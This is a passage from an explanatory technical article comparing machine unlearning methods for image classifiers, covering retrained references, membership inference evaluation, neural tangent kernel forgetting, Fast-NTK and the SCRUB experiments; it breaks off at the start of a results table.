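# Comparing machine unlearning methods that need different architectures, pretrained models or dataset sizes

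## Why unlearning methods cannot always share one setting

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The term dates from a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Much of the interest comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their data, but a model can keep traces of a photograph after the file is deleted. Engineers also want to remove the influence of mislabelled, outdated or deliberately poisoned examples. Researchers have proposed many methods, but it is difficult to say which is best, partly because they do not all run on the same network, data and starting weights.

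### The original model and the retrained reference

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition with the following scenario. A neural network learns to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people later ask for their data to be deleted. The network trained on all the photographs is the original model. The photographs that must be deleted make up the forget set, and the rest make up the retain set. The obvious remedy is to discard the original model and train a new one, called the retrained reference, on the retain set alone. The retrained reference never saw the forget set, so it holds nothing that needs removing. However, training it takes about as much computation as training the original did, and the process must be repeated for the next deletion request.

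Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model so that no influence of the forget set remains. Triantafillou and colleagues know of no other way to unlearn exactly in deep networks, although a system built from several sub-models may only need to retrain those trained on the forget set. Approximate unlearning edits the original model's weights and aims to come close to a model retrained without the forget set, using much less computation.

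"Close" can have a precise meaning here. Training involves chance (the initial weights, the order of the images), so retraining and unlearning each produce a distribution of possible models. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. For most approximate methods nobody can derive these values from theory, which leaves experiments.

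Many of those experiments use two simple approximate methods as baselines. Fine-tuning continues to train the original model on only the retain set, so that it gradually forgets what it learned from the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set, the reverse of ordinary training.

### Measurements, and why they need a reference

Researchers evaluate unlearning mainly by measuring three accuracies. Accuracy on the forget set is meant to show how much the deleted examples still influence the model. Accuracy on the retain set shows whether unlearning harmed performance on the remaining training examples, and accuracy on test data, which no version of the model was trained on, shows whether the model still generalises. Researchers also record running time, since a method slower than retraining has little point.

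Accuracy alone can miss traces of the deleted data, so most evaluations add a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. The attack works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced a version in which the attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker collects each shadow model's outputs on its training records, labeled "in", and on an equal number of other records, labeled "out". The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target's outputs.

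Unlearning papers mostly use attacks that take less compute, but they score them differently. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) trains an attacker to distinguish the unlearned model's losses on forget examples from its losses on test examples. The method succeeds if the attacker's accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) trains its attacker on retain and test examples instead and reports the percentage of the forget set that the attacker classifies as unseen, so a higher score is better. A score of 50% therefore means different things in the two papers.

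After unlearning, the age predictor should be about as accurate on a deleted photograph as on a stranger's. A network that never saw a particular woman's photograph can still estimate her age, because it has seen thousands of similar faces. If the unlearned model fails on her photograph far more often than on a stranger's, an observer can infer that her photograph was deleted, which Kurmanji and colleagues treat as a privacy risk. They aim for maximal error on the forget set only in other applications, such as removing a bias, where the model should never again produce the old label.

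For privacy, then, the target is whatever the retrained reference scores, and researchers read most measurements as a gap to retraining: the difference between the unlearned model's score and the reference's score in the same setting. A setting here means one combination of architecture, starting weights, dataset, forget set and training recipe. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, average four such gaps,

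$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(|RA-RA^*| + |UA-UA^*| + |TA-TA^*| + |MIA-MIA^*|\right),$$

where RA is retain accuracy, UA is 100% minus forget accuracy, TA is test accuracy, MIA is the attack score and the asterisk marks the retrained reference. Running time stays outside the average.

Goel and others, cited by Kurmanji and colleagues, object to using a retrained model as the reference because retraining with different hyperparameters can lead to a different distribution of models, so a method may score worse for not matching one particular retrained network. Some reference is still necessary, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning" for language models, argues that anyone who claims to have removed the influence of data should compare against an explicit retraining reference or a clearly stated proxy.

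### When 60% is right and when it is wrong

Suppose an unlearned model classifies 60% of its forget set correctly. The retrained reference models of Khalil and colleagues show that whether this is a good result depends on the setting. The datasets are three standard collections of small images: CIFAR-10, with ten classes such as trucks and ships; CIFAR-100, with a hundred; and TinyImageNet, with two hundred. The architectures are ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The last column gives the difference between the hypothetical model's 60% and the retrained model's accuracy.

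| Dataset and network | Forget set | Forget accuracy of the retrained reference | Gap for a model at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT | random 10% | 61.3% | 1.3 points |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | random 10% | 63.8% | 3.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | random 10% | 75.7% | 15.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | random 10% | 95.2% | 35.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | all trucks | 0% | 60 points |

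In the top row the model is nearly perfect. Two rows from the bottom it can no longer recognise images that a network never trained on them would recognise, and in the bottom row it still recognises trucks when it should not be able to. The last two rows differ only in the forget set. When a random tenth of the images is removed, the reference still learns from many other trucks and classifies 97.4% of the forgotten trucks correctly. When every truck is removed, it has no truck category and labels 69.3% of them as automobiles. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) found the same pattern in *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 methods, with their own ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The reference scored 93.4% when the forget set was a fifth of one class, 90.1% when it was 1,000 images from all classes, and 0% when it was a whole class.

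The attack score also varies between settings. When Khalil and colleagues removed a random 10% of the data, the retrained reference scored 11% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on TinyImageNet, although it had not been trained on the forget set in either case.

Subtracting the reference accounts for differences in the target between settings, but gaps from two settings still aren't directly comparable, because some settings are harder for some methods. With a random 10% of the data removed, fine-tuning has an average gap of 0.65 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 14.78 with ViT on CIFAR-100. NoT, a method that flips the sign of the weights in chosen layers, has the smallest gap of the five baselines in the first setting (0.30) and the second largest in the other (9.20). Comparing NoT's result on CIFAR-10 with another method's result with ViT on CIFAR-100 therefore can't establish which method is better,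 and a fair comparison needs both methods in the same setting.

### How varied the settings have been

Published unlearning experiments seldom share one setting. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds "little standardization" in how researchers measure performance, and the networks and data vary too. Kim and colleagues tabulate the backbones and datasets of eight earlier works published between 2020 and 2024. All eight use ResNet-18, but three use nothing else, three add the older All-CNN network, two add deeper ResNets, and only one includes a vision transformer. The table names a version of CIFAR as the dataset for three works, TinyImageNet for two, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) for two and MNIST (handwritten digits) for one. Six of the works forget a single class, one forgets up to ten, and the table gives no number for the other.

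The largest of these datasets has about 110,000 images. The row for the paper that presents the table lists ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million, and the removal of 100 to 300 classes from ResNet-50 and two more recent architectures. It does not include ResNet-18. The table also has no column for starting weights, which can differ even within one paper. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, specifies a pretrained ResNet-18 for TinyImageNet but mentions no pretraining for the networks it uses on MNIST and CIFAR.

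### Four obstacles to a common setting

Some of this variety comes from habit, and a benchmark could remove it by prescribing a common setting. The rest comes from the methods themselves, which need different data and models. Li and colleagues give these differing requirements as a reason why a unified comparison is difficult. The requirements fall into four kinds.

A method may need a pretrained backbone, a network already trained on other data. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) proposes neural tangent kernel forgetting, which treats the network as a linear function of its weights. The justification is that fine-tuning a pretrained network changes its weights little, so it does not apply when training starts from random weights.

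Other methods require a particular architecture or training procedure. Sharded training (SISA) divides the data among several models so that a deletion request affects only some of them. Because this division happens before training, SISA cannot work on a network that has already been trained as a single model.

An unlearning method may need too much memory or time to run at a larger scale. Amnesiac unlearning saves the changes that each training step makes to the weights, and later undoes the steps that involved the forget set. Li and colleagues needed 428 gigabytes to store those changes in experiments with a ResNet-18 and 50,000 small images. The storage needed grows with the size of the network and the number of training steps, so it soon becomes impractical for a larger model on a larger dataset. Running time can be prohibitive too. In the same benchmark, L-CODEC took about eight times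 as long as retraining.

Finally, a method may need data that others do without. Mixed-Linear Forgetting, introduced in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020), requires a "core" portion of the training data that will never need forgetting. One set of weights is trained on the core data in the usual way, and a second set, which enters the model linearly, is trained on all the data that people might withdraw. For the age predictor, this would mean finding a large set of face images from people who will never withdraw them. Even a fairly ordinary benchmark, *Deep Unlearn* (2024), assumes that every method can use the original weights, the retain set, the forget set and a validation set. A company that has discarded its training data could not meet that condition.

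Several obstacles can apply to one method. Neural tangent kernel forgetting also uses a lot of memory, and Mixed-Linear Forgetting changes the architecture and the training as well as the data.

### Four responses

Researchers can include methods that do not scale by shrinking the setting for every method. Kurmanji and colleagues added a small-scale experiment with five classes and 100 training images per class because neural tangent kernel forgetting does not scale beyond it. This allows every method to be compared, but only on 500 images, and the methods might rank differently on 50,000.

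A comparison can also impose one method's requirement on all the others. For consistency with earlier work, the same paper pretrained every original model, including those meant for methods that don't need it. Later work has also chosen pretraining without a method requiring it. *DISCERN* (2026) starts every original model from weights trained on ImageNet, and "retraining" means fine-tuning those weights on the retain set. This affects the retrained model used as the reference as well as the methods being compared. The retrained model keeps what it learned from similar pictures in ImageNet, so it may recognise many forgotten images that a network trained from scratch would not.

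Omitting the method is simpler and often the only honest option. In *MUBox*, GKT and UNSIR can only forget whole classes, so Li and colleagues report them for that task and leave them out of comparisons where the forget set is part of a class. Omitting a method lowers its coverage, the share of a benchmark's settings in which it has a result. If the missing settings were the hard ones, an average over the available results can make the method look better than it is.

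The remaining option is to let each method use its own setting. Li and colleagues did this for neural tangent kernel forgetting and for Fisher forgetting, a related method that adds noise to the weights. The original model in that setting has a test accuracy of 81.2%, compared with 93.2% for the ResNet-18 that most of the other methods start from. Comparing each method with a model retrained in the same setting could account for some of this difference, but the results table lists no retrained model for that setting. When the forget set is part of one class, the table gives neural tangent kernel forgetting a forget-accuracy gap of +6.6 points. This is exactly 100% minus the 93.4% that the retrained model scored in the main setting, which suggests that Li and colleagues subtracted the main setting's reference from a score in the other setting.

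## Neural tangent kernel forgetting: pretraining and very small datasets

Neural tangent kernel forgetting estimates, in a single calculation, the weights a network would have if it had been trained without the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation, for which the result of training has an exact formula. The approximation is accurate only near suitable starting weights, and the formula involves matrices that grow quickly with the number of examples. Comparisons that include the method therefore tend to use pretrained models and very little data.

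### From a linear model to a change in the weights

Suppose a network has p weights and gives c outputs for each image, one per class. Write θ₀ for the weights before training on the dataset, f₀(x) for the outputs on image x at those weights, and w for the change that training makes to the weights. The linear approximation is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\,w,$$

where ∇f₀(x) is a matrix with c rows and p columns. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one weight changes. In a real network these rates vary as the weights move, but the approximation treats them as constant.

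Stacking these matrices for all N training images gives the gradient matrix J, with Nc rows and p columns. Let Y hold the correct outputs for the same images and f₀(D) the starting outputs. If p is larger than Nc, as it usually is for a deep network and a small dataset, many values of w fit the labels perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from θ₀, reaches the smallest of them:

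$$w_D = J^{\top}\Theta^{-1}\,(Y - f_0(D)), \qquad \Theta = JJ^{\top}.$$

The neural tangent kernel matrix, Θ, has Nc rows and Nc columns. Each entry compares the gradients of two outputs. If an entry is large and positive, a training step that raises one output also raises the other, so learning from one photograph affects the prediction for another.

Applying the formula to the retain set alone gives w_r, the change that retraining would have made. The forgetting step adds the difference, δ = w_r − w_D, to the trained weights. With subscripts r and f for the retain and forget sets, and Θ_rf = J_r J_fᵀ for the block of the kernel that compares them, the difference simplifies to

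$$\delta = P\,J_f^{\top} M V,$$

$$P = I - J_r^{\top}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}J_r, \qquad M = \left(\Theta_{ff} - \Theta_{rf}^{\top}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf}\right)^{-1},$$

$$V = \Theta_{rf}^{\top}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\,(Y_r - f_0(D_r)) - (Y_f - f_0(D_f)).$$

Here I is the identity matrix. V is the difference between what the retrained linear model would output on the forget set and the labels. The product J_fᵀM converts that difference into a change of weights, and P removes any part of the change that would alter an output on the retain set. In the linear model, then, the outputs on forgotten images move exactly to where retraining would have put them, and the outputs on retained images do not move at all. (The published formulas contain sign errors, which the version here corrects.)

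A model with two weights and one output, all initially zero, illustrates the calculation. The retained example has gradient (1, 0) and label 1; the forgotten example has gradient (1, 1) and label 3. Training on both gives weights (1, 2), and training on the retained example alone gives (1, 0), so forgetting should shift the weights by (0, −2). In the formula, Θ_rr = 1, Θ_rf = 1 and Θ_ff = 2, so M = 1 and V = 1 − 3 = −2. P reduces the forgotten example's gradient to (0, 1), and multiplying this by M and V gives the same shift, (0, −2). The prediction for the forgotten example falls from 3 to 1, and the prediction for the retained example stays at 1.

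Golatkar and colleagues found that, for real networks, the linear model predicts the direction in which training moves the weights well but usually underestimates how far they move, so they rescale the shift with a geometric construction they call the "trapezium trick". They also got a better direction by computing the gradients at the trained weights instead of at θ₀. They add random noise to the weights to cover the remaining errors of the approximation. More noise removes more information about the forget set but raises the test error.

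### Why pretraining is part of the method

In theory, the linear approximation becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide. For networks of ordinary width, *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) warns that the kernel's prediction generally differs from the trained network's behavior, partly because such networks learn new features during training. A network that starts from random weights must learn all its features during training.

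Golatkar and colleagues therefore started from a pretrained network, whose weights move little during fine-tuning. They pretrained on CIFAR-100 for tests on CIFAR-10, on Lacuna-100 for tests on Lacuna-10 (a set of face photographs), and on the first 150 classes of TinyImageNet for tests on that dataset. They also changed weight decay, which normally penalizes large weights (‖θ‖²), to penalize distance from the pretrained weights instead (‖θ − θ₀‖²). The weight decay coefficient was 0.1 during fine-tuning, 200 times the one used in pretraining.

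The method did well under these conditions. Golatkar and colleagues fine-tuned All-CNN and ResNet-18 on 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, and then removed 25 images from one class. The error on the forget set and the success of a membership inference attack were both within the range of the retrained models. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise without first shifting the weights, reached a similar level of forgetting only with high error on the retain and test sets. As the weights moved along the calculated shift, the network's outputs on the forget set came steadily closer to the retrained model's all the way to the end of the shift, which supports the linear approximation more directly.

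However, the formula's target is a model fine-tuned on the retain set from the same pretrained weights θ₀, so any trace of the forget set in θ₀ remains in both the unlearned model and that target.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with a ResNet-18 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, and removed 100 images of one class. It used a network pretrained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, which contains those 100 images. The retrained reference started from the same pretrained network, so it had also learned from the forget set. The kernel method scored well against this reference, with an average gap of 3.23 points, compared with 9.49 for Fisher forgetting and 2.60 for RURK, the method that the paper introduces. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 keeps the forget set out of the reference, because CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have no images in common.

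### The cost of 500 images and of 50,000

The table gives the size of the calculation for Golatkar and colleagues' small dataset and for the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The figures are calculated from the formulas, at 4 bytes per number, rather than measured. They assume a full ResNet-18, which has 11,173,962 weights according to *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024).

| | 500 images, 5 classes | 50,000 images, 10 classes | Growth |
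|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the kernel matrix (Nc) | 2,500 | 500,000 | 200 times |
| Memory for the kernel matrix | 25 MB | 1 TB | 40,000 times |
| Memory for the gradient matrix | about 110 GB | about 22 TB | 200 times |
| Work to invert the kernel matrix directly | 2,500³ | 500,000³ | 8 million times |

With 500 images, the kernel matrix would fit on a phone, but the gradient matrix is hard to store. Software can avoid storing it whole by calculating the gradients in blocks and recalculating them when needed, but that takes more time. With 50,000 images, the kernel matrix is also too large for most machines' memory. Computing the kernel matrix Θ takes roughly p(Nc)² multiplications, which is more than the (Nc)³ needed to invert it whenever the network has more weights (p) than the kernel has rows (Nc).

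Golatkar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the computing resources it needs, and they suggest numerical techniques that build P piece by piece without storing all of it. According to *MUSO* (2024), methods of this kind are typically practical for only a few hundred examples. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2023), in *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, note that the computing resources needed for the forgetting step grow with the square of the number of training examples.

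Shrinking the network instead of the dataset can also make the method feasible. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* includes an experiment kept small enough to run the kernel method. The network has only 20,728 weights, and the training set is FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 small images of clothing. A kernel matrix for all these images would take up 1.4 TB. But when a network has fewer weights than the kernel has rows, an equivalent calculation can use a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which here needs only 1.7 GB.

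Even so, the kernel method took 676 seconds, 11 times as long as retraining, and it removed little. After a request to forget a random 80% of the training data, the model classified 88.8% of the forget set correctly, almost the same as before unlearning, while the retrained reference scored 85.4%. When the forget set was a whole class, the model still classified 32% of it correctly on average, and the result varied widely between runs. The test was also far from the conditions that the method was designed for. The reported training included no pretraining, and a network retrained without 80% of its data may well end up far from the original weights. The method's poor score on this smaller network is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform on a pretrained ResNet-18 that has to forget 25 images.

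### Fast-NTK: the same formula on fewer weights

*Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed by reducing p. It fine-tunes a small subset of a pretrained network's weights on the new dataset and leaves the rest fixed. To forget, it applies the same formula to that subset only.

In convolutional networks, the subset consists of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the signals between other layers. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input channels has 288 times as many weights as the batch normalisation layer that follows it. In vision transformers, Li, Hsu and colleagues train only "prompts", a few extra vectors inserted into the attention blocks. The trainable share ranges from 4.88% of the weights in MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, to 0.05% in ViT-Base, a transformer with 88 million weights.

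For 5,000 images in ten classes, the prompts reduce the gradient matrix of ViT-Base from about 17.6 TB to about 9 GB. The kernel matrix doesn't shrink, because its size depends on the number of images and classes. It needs 10 GB for 5,000 images and would need 1 TB for 50,000. Li, Hsu and colleagues calculate it exactly and leave approximations to future work.

At 50,000 images, the kernel would have 500,000 rows, but ViT-Base would have only about 44,000 trainable weights, so the gradients of the retained images could span every direction in which those weights can move. If they did, P would be zero, leaving no direction in which to change the weights to forget. Golatkar and colleagues show that when there are more rows than weights, the solution becomes the Newton update used in earlier forgetting methods. Running Fast-NTK on all of CIFAR-10 would therefore probably require a different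 formula as well as more memory.

The experiments used up to 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The convolutional networks were pretrained on CIFAR-100 and the transformers on ImageNet-1K. The forget set was always one whole class. The table compares Fast-NTK with the retrained model and with a baseline that fine-tunes the model on random labels for the forget set. The held-out test images can include the forgotten class, which lowers even the retrained model's accuracy.

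| Network and data | Trainable share | Held-out accuracy, retrained | Fast-NTK | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | 0.11% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10, 500 per class | 0.05% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, 500 per class | 4.88% | 71.8% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10, 500 per class | 0.51% | 65.6% | 60.6% | 61.2% |
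| ViT-Base, ImageNet-R, 20 classes of 50 images | 0.06% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 20.0% |

Fast-NTK matches the retrained model closely on CIFAR-10 with transformers and less closely elsewhere. Its advantage over random labels is under one point in three of the five settings, and with ResNet-110 random labels come slightly closer to retraining. Every method scores 0% or close to it on the forget set in all five settings, so forget-set accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Forgetting a whole class is easy in this respect because the model only has to stop predicting one label. Golatkar and colleagues tested a harder case, in which they removed 25 images from a class and kept the other 75.

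Another drawback of freezing most of a pretrained network is that the network may already contain information about the classes to be forgotten, as Li, Hsu and colleagues warn. They trained a new final layer on the pretrained ViT-Base, using 20 ImageNet-R classes with 20 images each, and the model correctly classified every image of the class they later removed. With a randomly initialised network, the figure was 49%. They report 2.5% after Fast-NTK and conclude that the method removes the information effectively. But 2.5% is far below the random network's score, and they give no figure for the retrained model, which starts with the same information about the class. The test therefore can't show whether the unlearned model resembles the retrained one.

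### Work since Fast-NTK

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same linear approximation in other ways. *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) analyses how repeated deletion requests affect a network, assuming that the approximation holds throughout training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the kernel in a theoretical argument about language models. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the approximation to remove data, but as part of Mixed-Linear Forgetting, with public data as the core portion.

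The experiment by Hsu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Fast-NTK, is more direct evidence about scale. They ran the original kernel method on 1,000 images, twice as many as Golatkar and colleagues had used six years earlier. They describe the method as unsuitable for large models and left it out of their tests on the full CIFAR-10 dataset and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their eleven baselines do not include Fast-NTK.

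### Whether Fast-NTK can stand in for the original method

Fast-NTK could be used in a benchmark with large models and its result reported as neural tangent kernel forgetting, but whether this is reasonable depends on how the original model was trained. If training changed only the batch normalisation layers or the prompts, Fast-NTK is the right form of the method, because the derivation concerns the weights that training can change. The full version would be wrong in that case, since it would estimate the effect of retraining weights that never changed.

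The substitution fails on most image benchmarks because they train every weight, so the forget set has influenced the convolutional or attention layers, which Fast-NTK leaves unchanged. A benchmark could train a separate original model for Fast-NTK with most of the weights fixed, but this model would need its own retrained reference, and its results would come from a different setting than those of the other methods.

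Li, Hsu and colleagues did not run Fast-NTK and the original method side by side, so their results don't show how much Fast-NTK's restriction reduces accuracy or forgetting. An experiment small enough to be practical would use the 500-image setting, where both versions run, remove the same 25 images with each, and compare each result with a model retrained in the same way as its own original. If the gap from the retrained model were similar for both versions across several networks and forget sets, Fast-NTK's results on 5,000 images would at least be indirect evidence about the original method. Until someone runs this experiment, a benchmark should list Fast-NTK under its own name and leave the original method's entry blank wherever the original cannot run.

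## The SCRUB comparison of 2023: a small and a large setting

When Kurmanji and colleagues introduced the unlearning method SCRUB, they wanted to compare it with both neural tangent kernel forgetting and methods that run on full datasets. No single setting allowed this, so they ran experiments in a small setting that includes the kernel method and a large setting that leaves it out.

### SCRUB and its competitors

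SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound) starts from two copies of the original model. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the student, learns to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. The disagreement on an image x is

$$d(x; w) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x; w_o)\,\|\,p(x; w)\big),$$

where w_o stands for the teacher's weights, w for the student's, and p for the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. If the teacher gives an image a 90% chance of being an airplane and 10% of being an automobile, a student that answers 50–50 has a divergence of 0.37, and a student that reverses the two numbers has one of 1.76. With N_r retained and N_f forgotten images, SCRUB minimises

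$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x_r} d(x_r; w) + \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x_r, y_r)} \ell(f(x_r; w), y_r) - \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x_f} d(x_f; w).$$

The first term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on the retain set, the second is the ordinary training loss on the retained labels, and the third rewards disagreement with the teacher on the forget set. The constants α and γ set the relative weights of the three terms.

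These aims conflict, and training on all three terms at once makes the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass through the forget set that increases disagreement and a pass through the retain set that repairs the damage. It ends with extra retain passes. Disagreement has no upper limit, so the number of forget passes matters a great deal. When Kurmanji and colleagues made only forget passes, accuracy also fell on the retain and validation sets.

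A variant, SCRUB+R, is designed to stop at the right level of forgetting for privacy. It saves the student after every pass and, at the end, measures the final student's error on validation images from the same class as the forget set. If the student's error on the forget set is higher than this validation error, SCRUB+R goes back to the saved student whose forget-set error was closest to it. The validation error serves as an estimate of the right forget-set error, so SCRUB+R doesn't need a retrained reference model.

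The baseline NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent. Its loss is

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{(x_r, y_r)} \ell(f(x_r; w), y_r) - (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x_f, y_f)} \ell(f(x_f; w), y_f),$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. NegGrad+ pushes the model away from the labels of the forgotten images, while SCRUB pushes it away from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Earlier papers had used a weaker baseline with the second term alone.

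Two more baselines, from Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru, change only the last layers of the network. CF-k ("catastrophically forgetting") fine-tunes those layers on the retain set, and EU-k ("exact unlearning") resets them and then retrains them on the retain set. The frozen layers have already learned from the forget set, so EU-k is not exact unlearning for the whole network, despite its name.

Fisher forgetting comes from an earlier 2020 paper by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto. It adds noise to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance αB⁻¹. B is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain-set loss, so a weight gets little noise if changing it would quickly raise that loss and a lot if it would not. The constant α, which is unrelated to SCRUB's α, sets the overall amount of noise. Computing B exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the method uses an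 approximation related to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight.

### The two designs

Both settings use two architectures, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, and data from CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities. The small versions of the datasets, CIFAR-5 and Lacuna-5, keep five classes each. The table gives the design for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR data.

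| | Small setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 5 | 10 |
| Training images | 500 (100 per class) | 40,000 (4,000 per class) |
| Network | ResNet with 60% fewer filters in each block | full ResNet-18 |
| Forget set | 25 airplanes | all 4,000 dogs, or 100 of them |
| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 |
| SCRUB's forget and retain passes | 10 and 10 | 2 and 3 for the whole class, 5 and 5 for 100 images |
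| NegGrad+ weight β | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| Weight decay for SCRUB and NegGrad+ | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Kernel method | included | left out |

Removing 60% of the filters shrinks the network by more than 60%. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its number of filters times the number in the previous layer, so most layers keep only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their weights.

Kurmanji and colleagues report averages and standard deviations over three random seeds, but some of the small-setting averages must come from more runs. For example, a forget error of 40.8% on 25 images is possible as an average of five runs but not of three.

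An appendix tests an even larger network, a VGG16 with almost 138 million weights, on CIFAR-100, but it includes only SCRUB, NegGrad+ and one other baseline. When the forget set was a whole class of 400 images, SCRUB's forget error was 100% in all three runs, the same as the retrained model's. Its test error was 38.3 ± 3.1%, compared with 36.9 ± 1.0% for retraining. NegGrad+ reached a forget error of only 49.5 ± 12.8% and raised the test error to 43.2 ± 3.1%.

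### How earlier requirements spread to every method

To stay consistent with earlier work, Kurmanji and colleagues pretrained every network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-100 and Lacuna-100, the datasets that Golatkar and colleagues had used. They pretrained the networks the same way in the large setting, but did not include the kernel method there.

Pretraining also changed the EU-k baseline, which normally resets the last layers to random values but here reset them to the pretrained weights. Its results in the large setting varied widely between datasets. With the ResNet and a whole class removed, its forget error was 98.8 ± 0.2% on CIFAR-10 but 4.1 ± 0.8% on Lacuna-10, while the retrained model's was almost 100% on both. Without a run that used a random reset, it is unclear whether the pretrained weights were responsible. Hsu and colleagues, who trained their CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and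 reset more layers, got a forget error of 100% from EU-k when they removed a whole class.

Kurmanji and colleagues also left out data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), again for consistency with earlier work. They acknowledge that their original models overfit more than state-of-the-art CIFAR models. Before unlearning, their ResNet-18 had a test error of about 17% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 5% for Hsu and colleagues' ResNet-18. Overfitting makes membership inference easier, so the attack results may not hold for better-trained models.

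### Forget error on 25 images

The table gives the forget error, in percent, for the four small experiments on bias removal, where a higher error is better.

| Network and data | Retrained | SCRUB | NegGrad+ | Kernel method | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-5 | 28.8 ± 5.9 | 40.8 ± 1.8 | 41.3 ± 6.1 | 22.4 ± 9.2 | 4.8 ± 5.2 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-5 | 28.8 ± 9.1 | 40.8 ± 8.2 | 36.0 ± 10.6 | 13.6 ± 8.3 | 15.2 ± 16.8 |
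| ResNet, Lacuna-5 | 4.8 ± 3.4 | 24.8 ± 5.2 | 1.3 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 6.4 ± 8.3 |
| All-CNN, Lacuna-5 | 4.7 ± 6.4 | 25.3 ± 4.1 | 12.0 ± 13.9 | 3.3 ± 4.7 | 39.3 ± 40.4 |

By that standard, SCRUB clearly beats the kernel method. But the kernel method is designed to match the retrained model, and it comes closer than SCRUB in three of the four experiments. With the ResNet on CIFAR-5, the kernel method's gap to retraining is 6.4 points, compared with 12.0 for SCRUB. The two Lacuna-5 results are weaker evidence. Each of the 25 images accounts for 4 points of error, and the retrained model misclassifies only about one, so the original model, with an error of 0%, is close to the target before any unlearning.

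SCRUB's forget errors are high partly because Kurmanji and colleagues looked for hyperparameters that gave a high forget error while keeping the retain and validation errors low. SCRUB+R might have come closer to retraining, but they report no results for it in the small setting.

The attack results show that a high forget error can harm privacy. When the forget set was 100 dog images from CIFAR-10, the membership inference attack identified forgotten images with 78.0 ± 2.5% accuracy after SCRUB, compared with 65.3 ± 0.5% before any unlearning and 54.0 ± 1.6% for the retrained model. SCRUB+R reduced the accuracy to 58.7 ± 1.9%. All the attack results come from the large setting or from VGG16, so the paper does not test the kernel method on privacy, the application where matching the retrained model matters most.

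### The class-confusion test

An experiment with wrong labels gives the clearest result against the kernel method. In CIFAR-5, Kurmanji and colleagues labelled 50 airplanes as automobiles and 50 automobiles as airplanes, trained the original model on this data, and made those 100 images the forget set. Successful unlearning should remove the confusion between the two classes. They repeated the experiment on the full CIFAR-10 with 2,000 wrong labels in each class.

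The table gives the percentage of test images from the two confused classes that each model assigned to a wrong class. Lower is better.

| | CIFAR-5, narrow ResNet | CIFAR-10, full ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
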